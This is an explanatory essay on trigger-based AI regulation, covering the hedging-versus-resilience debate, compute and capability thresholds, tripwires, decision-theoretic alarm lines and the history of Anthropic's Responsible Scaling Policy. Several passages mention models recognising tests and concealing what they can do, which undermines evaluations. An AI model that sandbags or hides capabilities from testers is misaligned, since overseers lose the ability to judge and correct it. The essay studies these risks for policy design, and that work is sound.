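# Adaptive and trigger-based AI regulation: light rules that tighten when AI capabilities cross a threshold

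## What do hedging and resilience ask for, and where do triggers fit in?

Trigger-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) keeps legal duties light until a measurement (the indicator) crosses a set line (the threshold), then tightens them in a way lawmakers decided beforehand. The trigger is the rule that crossing the threshold brings a stated response. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and close for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Traders know the rule in advance, and it doesn't restrict their trading on an ordinary day.

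Such rules attract interest in AI policy because the people who advise governments disagree about how much time there is to prepare. Some forecasters expect superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at every important intellectual task, within years. They favour hedging, which means accepting drawbacks now to limit the damage if very capable AI arrives soon. Others expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and put resilience first, meaning society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm from any source. Much of what the two groups want is compatible, but they disagree about whether governments should restrict who may build or release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

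### The resilience view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the resilience view its best-known statement in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They argue mainly that AI's effects will arrive slowly, because a new method changes little until somebody builds a product with it, people adopt the product, and firms and laws are adapted to it. Each step limits how fast change can happen. Electric dynamos barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Where errors can do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. A tool from the company Epic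 for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

If this is right, the risks of AI arise mostly when people deploy it, and society will have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They want governments to fund research on how attackers actually use AI, monitor its uses and failures, and tell researchers what evidence would change policy.

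Narayanan and Kapoor also propose a resilience programme, and they sort its measures by how well each would work if their forecast were wrong. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems and technical expertise in government would help however AI develops. Other measures rely on AI being normal: more competition, several regulators instead of one, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still pursue them cautiously while governments improve their "readiness to change course" if the trajectory of AI changes.

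They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models, export controls and bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread, so enforcement would have to grow harsher as training grew cheaper. They also argue that restrictions would concentrate the market and leave defences brittle if a model leaked. They also object on grounds of legitimacy: a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and the imminence of superintelligence is, in their view, such a belief. This objection is serious for anyone who wants restrictions today, but it has less force against a restriction that takes effect only on evidence both sides agreed in advance to accept.

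### The hedging view and its arithmetic

At the center of the opposing camp is the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group whose scenario *AI 2027* (2025) described AI systems taking over AI research and soon reaching superintelligence. The group answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and it thinks the most aggressive users, rather than cautious hospitals, set the pace of adoption. One study it cites found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without any decision by their institutions. AI companies, meanwhile, immediately use their newest models on the work that matters most for further progress.

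Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised the same worry with Narayanan in a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She fears that companies will apply AI almost only to AI research, so that most of its effects on the outside world arrive late and close together. Slow uptake in law or medicine would then give the public very little information about what was coming.

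The group's requests have since grown more specific. In July 2026 it published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that serves as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare. Its follow-up on domestic rules, *How to pace the US frontier*, discusses moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level, which is in effect a threshold. The idea has support inside the industry. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

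Underneath these proposals lies a comparison of two mistakes. If the forecasters are wrong, early preparation wastes money and delays some of the benefits of AI. If they are right and nobody has prepared, the loss may be irreversible. Let *p* be the probability that dangerously capable AI arrives soon, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss which preparation would prevent, and *C* the cost of preparing, which society pays in either case. Preparing is worthwhile when

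*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, for illustration only, that the loss would be 1,000 times the cost of preparing, and that preparation would prevent a tenth of the loss. Preparing is then worth the cost if *p* exceeds 1%, so a minister could support it even while thinking the forecasters are almost certainly wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt every term in this calculation. Nobody has a reference class of similar events or a precise model from which to derive *p*, and personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The cost includes lost freedom and legitimacy, which no one knows how to quantify. Their most damaging doubt is about *e*, which could be negative if restrictions concentrate power and weaken other defences. A larger potential catastrophe would then strengthen the case against the policy.

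The AI Futures Project responds well to doubts about the probability of the risk, but less well to doubts about whether restrictions would work. It points out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore it. It recalls that in early March 2020 some commentators treated a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to plan for, because the virus had not yet been shown to spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. It argues that deep uncertainty does not justify acting as if safety were certain. That seems right, but it only establishes that the risk deserves some response, not that a particular restriction would reduce it. On that question, the group mostly replies that its critics have misdescribed its position, and that it does not propose to ban open models while leaving the large companies alone. The asymmetry of potential harms is therefore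 a persuasive argument for measures that can hardly backfire, such as monitoring, but a much weaker one for restrictions on development.

### Why waiting is not free

More evidence would narrow the dispute, but waiting for it has a drawback that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can change its course easily but do not know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, firms, jobs and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited a British royal commission from the first years of the motor car whose members thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads, so rules based on the best evidence of the day would have dealt with dust. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct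 if they turn out to be mistaken.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a similar problem that it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Rules can become entrenched just as technologies can, so a bad early rule can cause lasting problems. The report recommends no policy, although Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of its forewords, singles out capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments as practical approaches.

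Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the late end of the dilemma, when AI is hard to regulate, could arrive suddenly. In a debate with Narayanan, Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), he said that the time to intervene is before companies have superintelligent systems, because afterwards they will use those systems to lobby the government and the president will insist on the need to beat China. Narayanan doesn't expect such a moment, but he conceded that "we're in a bad place" if capabilities accelerate massively and research on controlling AI does not.

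### The compromise

Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would support a pause in AI development if a trial showed that an AI system could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He first answered that tests should reveal the danger earlier, and that screening the materials for synthesis would be a better remedy than a pause. Cotra then asked him to assume that, by bad luck, the first trial already showed the full capability. Narayanan allowed that some version of a pause could be warranted, provided that the evidence was compelling and that a pause would really keep the capability from attackers, which it would not if open models were competitive with the frontier. Cotra replied that by then people might wish they had restricted open models two years before. Narayanan said there was "certainly some value in having that lever", but he doubted that future risks could justify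 restricting open models now.

The exchange comes close to a trigger, though neither person drafts one. The sceptic names an observation that would change his mind about a drastic measure, and the hedger asks what must already be in place for that measure to work.

The two camps have since come to agree on much about measurement. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, calls for frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and governments to build the expertise to follow the industry. It also calls for governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of capability gains inside a company. Members of both camps are working together on metrics that would show early which of their two futures is under way. Some of the essay's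 forecasts quickly became outdated, but its policy recommendations do not depend on them.

Agreeing on which indicators to watch doesn't settle what to do when they change. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This leaves the decision about whether to regulate for later. Triggers go a step further, because governments decide now what they will do if an indicator crosses a threshold. This is attractive because nobody has to settle the argument about *p* first. Measurement and preparation start immediately, but the restriction takes effect only if the threshold is crossed.

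A conditional rule partly answers an objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that compromise between the worldviews is "unlikely to work" because measures that help in one future do harm in the other. They are right about compromises that average the two programmes, because a half-strength licensing scheme would concentrate the market somewhat and contain a superintelligence poorly. A conditional rule keeps the restriction at full strength but applies it only in the future that seems to need it, though it still does harm if it is triggered in the wrong one.

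Lawmakers have several tools available. An if-then commitment is a promise or duty of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and some AI companies have adopted their own. Developers or regulators check for capability X with a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something, usually something dangerous. A statutory threshold sets the trigger in law, often as an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, while a review clause requires them to reassess the rule by a set date but leaves it in force. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test products under supervision and under relaxed or adapted rules. An emergency power lets an authority act immediately, without first completing the ordinary procedure. Only if-then commitments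 and statutory thresholds are triggers in the strict sense. Sunset and review clauses depend on dates, sandboxes provide evidence, and emergency powers usually depend on an official's judgement.

As an argument, the compromise says that governments can leave AI development largely free today without giving up protection against a catastrophe. It needs three premises:

1. The danger gives measurable warning, so that an indicator crosses its threshold before the harm occurs.
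2. The response can take effect before the harm does.
3. Those who decide will apply the rule honestly when the time comes.

The stock-market rule meets all three premises. The index is public and changes by the second, exchanges can stop trading almost immediately, and no official has to decide whether a 7% fall counts. For AI, each premise is disputed. If a hedger gives each one an 80% chance of holding, assuming the ones before it hold, the trigger works about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). That may be more than enough for someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, but someone who expects it within a few years will want some restrictions in place earlier.

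On the question of warning, Narayanan expects progress to be continuous, partly by default and partly because good research can make it so. He told Cotra that people who call for intervention should propose a continuous measure tied to the real world. She suggested looking inside AI companies for systems that reach the level of a team leader, handle procurement and move significant sums of money. He said that such evidence would substantially change his views. But outsiders cannot see it without the transparency rules that both of them support, and Cotra doubted that they would get such deep access. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing the models before release could also miss a dangerous capability.

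The second premise depends on response lag, the time between crossing a threshold and having working safeguards. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, which is a short time for any legislature. On Narayanan's timescale of decades, a lag of a year or two would matter little.

The AI Futures Project illustrates the harm of delay with climate change, the American federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in large cities. In each case, people could measure the trend for years but did too little about it. These cases show more clearly that governments often fail to act on evidence than that they should act without it. Adopting a rule in advance changes the politics somewhat, because opponents must then repeal the rule or openly ignore it, rather than just block a new law. They would still have a strong incentive to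 argue that the indicator had measured the wrong thing.

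## What should a trigger measure, and where should the line be set?

Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically because a public index already measures how far prices have fallen. No such index exists for the danger posed by AI, so lawmakers who want a trigger have to choose a measurable proxy for danger and then decide what level of it should tighten the rules.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, argues that thresholds are imperfect but necessary. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold puts each model on one side or the other. Lawmakers also tend to choose something easy to measure, even when the risk itself is hard to measure.

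### The parts of a trigger

A trigger needs more than an indicator and a number. Suppose a legislature fears that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons, and passes this rule. Before a developer releases a frontier model, a government laboratory must give the model to 40 people with no training in biology and ask them to complete a harmless task about as difficult as making a dangerous virus.

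| Part of the trigger | In the invented rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The number of novices who complete the task |
| Threshold | 10 of the 40 |
| Who measures | The government laboratory |
| Who declares the threshold crossed | The head of the national AI agency, who must do so within seven days of a result of 10 or more |
| Response | The developer keeps the model's parameters private and blocks hazardous biology questions |
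| Condition for standing down | In two later trials, with new defences in place outside the company, fewer than 5 novices succeed |

The agency head has no choice once the result arrives. If the law said "may" instead of "must", the agency head would have discretion and the rule would not be a trigger. The developer doesn't do the measuring, which is also important. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier AI rule in New York that let firms decide whether it applied to them, and "widespread null compliance" followed.

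Drafters most easily forget to specify when a restriction should be lifted. A model does not lose abilities over time, so the condition for lifting the restriction has to concern the world around the model. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA might start screening every order, so that novices fail however good the advice they get. The rule sets the lower line at 5 rather than 10 so that the restriction doesn't switch on and off when results hover around the threshold.

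A trial can also land on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. If the model would help 20% of all novices succeed, a trial of 40 people would still reach the threshold about 27% of the time. If it would help 30%, the trial would fall short about 20% of the time. A larger trial would make both errors less likely but would cost more and take longer.

### Five indicators compared

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible indicators into four families: properties of the developer, the cost of making the model, the model itself, and its impact on the world. By default, they advise choosing the family that matches the rule's purpose. A law meant to spare startups can base its trigger on revenue, while a law against misuse should base it on what models can do. They then ask when the quantity becomes known, how easily people can agree on a measurement, and whether outsiders can check it.

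| Indicator | Catches | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Expensive new models, before training starts | Cheap models derived from expensive ones; abilities that come from tools or long computation in use | Very little |
| Capability evaluations | The dangerous ability itself | Abilities that testers fail to draw out or that a model conceals | From hours of computing to months of laboratory work |
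| Incidents | Harms that nobody predicted | A first event that is already a catastrophe; events that nobody reports | Little for firms, much more for the agency that investigates |
| Speed of AI research | A general acceleration, before its results reach the public | Which particular danger will follow | Access to company secrets |
| Company size | Firms that can afford to comply | Small firms with powerful models | Almost nothing |

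Company size is the easiest of these indicators to measure and the least useful. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are small by headcount, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential model. A headcount rule could miss all four and cover a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI. Measuring a firm's spending on AI makes more sense. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, describe recent proposals that add up everything a company spends on AI research or on compute, including the compute its models use after release.

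An incident-reporting system can reveal dangers that no regulator thought to list, and it burdens firms only when something has gone wrong. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, because broad definitions have left other agencies with too many trivial reports. Investigating incidents is expensive, and the American cybersecurity agency's mandatory reporting scheme is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Doctors and manufacturers also often fail to report incidents, such as adverse reactions to vaccines, even when the law requires it.

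A trigger based on incident reports would probably make under-reporting worse. Aviation regulators encourage people to report safety problems by giving them some immunity from enforcement. If the third serious report in a year brought restrictions on a company's best product, its staff would have good reason to call the third event minor. Incident-based triggers therefore suit harms that start small and recur, such as fraud, provided someone other than the developer can report them.

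### Training compute

Legislators have used training compute more than any other indicator, largely because developers can estimate it before training begins. They have to reserve chips and pay for electricity, so they know roughly how much compute a model will need. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The data centre's operator can check the figure.

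*Training Compute Thresholds*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that these features, and compute's correlation with capability, make compute the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. The correlation is the weak point of this argument, and several developments have reduced it.

The first is efficiency. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the threshold is 10²⁵, developers could train a model with that capability below the threshold after about two years at the slow rate, or less than seven months at the fast rate. A regulator can lower the threshold, but it must then examine more and more models, and developers could eventually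 do the training on computers that nobody monitors.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, creates another gap. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute, so it stays under the threshold unless the law also counts the compute used to train the large model. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

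Finally, a model can do more with the same training if it computes for longer when it answers, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that computes for longer at run time. The threshold would then be wrong by a factor of 100, and no adjustment to the training figure could fix it, because the extra ability appears only when the model uses the extra computation. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that a deployed model's abilities depend heavily on whether it has tools such as a coding environment or a web browser.

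Few researchers conclude that lawmakers should drop compute. Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as a first filter to identify with little effort which developers deserve a closer look, and Ansari largely agrees. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats crossing the threshold as a reason to require reports and evaluations. Compute is good enough for deciding which models to test, but it is a poor basis for restricting them. Bommasani and colleagues also want laws to let regulators replace the metric itself, not just update the number.

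### Capability evaluations and tripwires

If the worry is what a model can do, the obvious approach is to test for it directly. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) tried to work out which capabilities deserve a trigger. At the time, AI companies had begun to publish if-then commitments but had not explained how they chose the capabilities in them. Karnofsky wrote the paper as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

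Karnofsky called such a capability a tripwire and set five conditions for a good one:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm.
- The safeguards are hard to build. If they were cheap, developers could simply adopt them now.
- Without safeguards, the capability brings a substantial chance of $10 billion in damage or a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide a test.
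- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

His six candidates were AI that could

- guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon,
- raise a modest state weapons programme to the level of top experts,
- make political or commercial persuasion far cheaper,
- bring a modest state's hacking up to the standard of the leading intelligence services,
- greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws, or
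- automate or dramatically accelerate AI research itself.

He was least sure of the damage estimates for the two hacking tripwires, because defenders could use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses.

The most useful part of the sketch is its proposal for harder tests. Companies in 2024 relied on fairly easy ones, such as written questions about pathogens. A model that failed them was clearly far from dangerous, but passing didn't show whether it could coach a novice through the real work. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as the trial of 40 novices in the invented rule. If a model passes a limit eval, no better test remains that could show it isn't dangerous, and he thought developers should then act as if the danger were real.

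Easy tests have lost much of their value. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had reached the top of all the company's cybersecurity evaluations, so those tests could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. The paper adds that test questions leak into training data and inflate scores, and that results change with the software testers build around a model, so two laboratories can get different results for the same system. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the results even less reliable.

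Capability evaluations also come late, because a model must exist before anyone can test it. Another gap in the invented rule is that it applies only before release. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not yet public.

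### The speed of AI research

Unlike the others, Karnofsky's last tripwire concerns the source of new capabilities rather than a particular weapon. He set it at the point where AI could do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or where progress became dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. This no longer looks remote in 2026. Anthropic reported that by August its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development, meaning they completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised.

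Chan and colleagues propose 14 ways to track this trend. Some are experiments, such as measuring how much less compute a given test score requires each year. Others use company records, such as how researchers spend their time, how the research budget is split between computers and people, and which actions an AI system may take without approval. They recommend using several measures together because any one can be misleading on its own. For example, a shrinking research staff could mean that AI is doing the work or that the company is short of money. Because much of this information is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals.

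Companies have started to publish some of these figures, but Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its automation metrics would trigger limits. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, of whom 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet many doubted that anyone could draw a good line. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared runaway acceleration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists real-time warning of rapid capability gains among the things the field still lacks.

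Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring whether people still understand the research, which avoids having to decide how much automation is too much. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of research and question the team responsible, as examiners question a doctoral student, and the team would have to answer without AI assistance. If nobody could explain a key aspect, work on it would stop until somebody could, and repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release models. The test sets a clear line and would detect a loss of human control that output figures miss. It would not detect a dangerous model whose makers understand it well, so it can complement capability evaluations but not replace them.

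### The Capability Surge Index

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies a tool from banking regulation to the same problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began requiring banks to hold extra capital during credit booms and letting them use it afterwards. Their reference point is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending, as a share of national output, has risen above its long-run trend. Mehta's Capability Surge Index would be the equivalent for AI. Safeguards would tighten when capabilities rose quickly across the industry and relax when progress slowed.

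The index starts from a score for each model that a leading company uses internally:

effective compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* rates its autonomy, and *R* rates its reach into other systems. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry so far. A model with 10²⁶ FLOP, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 4 × 10²⁵. The index tracks how fast the leading companies' combined score has grown over a window of weeks to a few quarters. Two faster signals supplement it: whether any model has crossed a declared threshold in a dangerous-capability test, and how fast scores are rising on standard tests of autonomous work.

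Mehta sets no number at which the index would bind. A public coordinator would have to respond to the index openly and give reasons, but would keep the final decision. Bank regulators call this guided discretion. The index is therefore not a trigger in the strict sense. The capability tests are closer to one, because a test result that crosses a declared line could tighten controls before the slower figures arrive.

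Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the current leader, so the leading model scores 1 however autonomous it becomes. If every company's systems became twice as autonomous in the same year, this part of the index would not change, and regulators would have to rely on the two supplementary signals.

Relaxing rules in calm periods is also harder to justify for AI than for banking, because existing AI capabilities remain when progress pauses, whereas risky loans shrink or default when a credit boom ends. A slowdown is a good reason to relax rules that exist because AI is advancing quickly, such as a waiting period between models, but not to relax protection against a weapon that a current model can help build. Mehta would reply partly with a political argument that rules which visibly loosen are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten.

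### Waiting until compliance is cheap

All these indicators measure danger or a proxy for it. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the AI regulation debate, instead propose measuring the cost of compliance. They expect AI to take over much of the compliance work, such as running evaluations, monitoring for security breaches and writing reports. Under an "automatability trigger", a legislature would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only when AI could do most of that work cheaply.

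They illustrate this with a law against exporting models that make it much easier for a non-specialist to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could tell which models it covers. The system could wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every regulated firm on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person could check. Small developers would then not need to hire the specialists that such testing requires today, and software firms would know that a market for the tool was coming.

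Even with these apparently strict error limits, most alarms would be false if dangerous models are rare. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, a tool that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce about ten false alarms for every true one. It would also be hard to show that the tool meets the standard. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a test needs 299 trials without a failure to leave less than a 5% chance of passing something that fails 1% of the time. By that arithmetic, the Secretary would need to try the tool on about 300 models known to be dangerous. Nobody has that many, and it would be unwise to assemble them.

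O'Keefe and Frazier concede that dangerous capabilities might arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. Delaying a rule until those tools exist protects firms from having to comply too early, but it leaves the public without the rule's protection in the meantime. Automation also can't reduce some burdens, such as a required six-month wait before a developer publishes a model's parameters. Automatability is thus a sensible condition for paperwork and routine testing. For rules meant to prevent catastrophes, a legislature could add a second trigger based on danger and have the rules take effect when either condition is met.

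### Where to draw the line

Wherever a regulator draws the line, some harmless models will end up above it or some dangerous ones below. The right place depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a model is dangerous. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, when the regulator restricts a harmless model, and *M* the cost of a missed alarm, when it leaves a dangerous one alone. Assume for now that acting averts the harm completely and that only false alarms cost anything. Then

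- the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and
- the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *M*.

Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

With *F* = 1 and *M* = 20, the line is at 1/21, or about 4.8%. It would be at 50% if the two mistakes were equally bad, and at about 1% if a missed alarm were 100 times worse. The formula is standard in other fields. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to security alerts in computer networks. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to deciding when to allocate a donated kidney outside the normal order.

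A regulator who follows this rule should expect to raise many false alarms, since 20 out of 21 models exactly at the 4.8% threshold are harmless. The policy is still right if it weighs false alarms correctly against missed dangers, but anyone who judged the agency by its record of alarms would think it incompetent.

This line assumes that the response prevents all of the harm, which is rarely true. If it prevents only a share *e*, the line becomes *F* / (*F* + *e* × *M*). In the example, a half-effective response should wait until *p* exceeds 9%, and one that prevents a tenth of the harm should wait until *p* exceeds 33%. A restriction may also have a cost when the alarm is true, because people lose the model's benefits either way. Counting that cost in both cases gives the comparison from the previous section, *p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, and moves the line for a fully effective response only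 from 4.8% to 5%.

The formula also treats the costs as known and fixed, and each decision as separate. In practice, a few well-publicised false alarms could make the next alarm harder to enforce. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for another test and the possibility that developers will adjust their behaviour to the line.

Each response needs its own threshold, because *F* depends on what the regulator does. If a lighter measure with an *F* of 0.1 would avert the same harm, it would be worth taking above 0.5%. If only a heavy measure with an *F* of 5 would work, the regulator should wait for 20%. A single threshold that triggers every duty at once will be too high for the light duties or too low for the heavy ones.

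### What noisy tests do to the line

The formula gives a probability, but a law has to specify a test result, so the regulator needs to convert one into the other. Suppose that 10% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 models, the test flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one has a chance of about 1.2%. The 4.8% line falls between these, so the regulator should restrict only the flagged models.

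Now suppose that models learn to recognise the test and hide what they can do, so that the test flags only 40% of the dangerous ones. Among the models that pass, 60 are dangerous and 810 are harmless, which means a passing model has a 6.9% probability of being dangerous. That is above the line, so the regulator should restrict a model whether it passes or fails. The test is then useless for the decision, and a trigger that requires a failed test would come too late.

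A clean result is even weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur considers a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. It would pass AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. Kaur's formula requires about 6,000 clean answers to tell this model from one that fails half as often, assuming that the two are equally likely at the start and that a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, it requires about 60,000. Kaur also shows that, for the one-in-1,000 harm, a single failed expert attack can provide as much reassurance as roughly 4,400 clean answers to standard prompts, if the attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. Those success rates are illustrative. Developers almost never publish the real ones, although they could measure the rate for dangerous models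 by attacking a model that they know to be dangerous.

Hedgers and sceptics disagree again about the starting probability, so they can agree on the indicator and the costs and still disagree about what a result requires. Suppose both accept the costs of 1 and 20 and use the test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. After a positive result, a hedger who started at 10% is at 50% and wants to act. A sceptic who started at 0.1% is at about 0.9%, well below the line, and does not want to act.

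A better test could lead them to agree. To move the sceptic from 0.1% past 4.8%, a positive result has to be about 50 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. In this test it is nine times as likely. Requiring positive results from two separate trials would raise the ratio to 81, provided the trials don't share a flaw that makes both wrong about the same harmless model.

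## What happened to AI companies' own if-then commitments?

AI companies have set if-then commitments for themselves since September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is the longest trial of the idea so far. Anthropic's policy is also the best documented, because the company publishes each revision with its reasons. But much of the evidence about how the policy worked comes from the company it was meant to restrain.

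### The original design

Karnofsky, who proposed the tripwires described above, developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He explained it a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example was a model that could walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model would have to make sure determined users couldn't get that advice out of it, and store its parameters where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both should not deploy or even keep the model, and should delay further development if necessary. Karnofsky, too, saw this as a compromise between people who disagree about timing.

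Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 would apply once a model could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It would require security that could stop thieves without state backing, and strong defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to fill in the details as those capabilities came closer.

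Anthropic committed to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. But there was always an exception, whose history is traced in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened it considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause to be binding.

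### What the commitments achieved

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) counts this as the main success because the commitment pushed the company to develop better classifiers. These are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons.

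Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes what this took inside the company, where he has worked full-time since January 2025. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and persuaded partners that offer Anthropic's models on other platforms to run the same classifiers. Most of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the work would have stalled without a public commitment that senior managers visibly supported, although he isn't sure this goal deserved so much effort.

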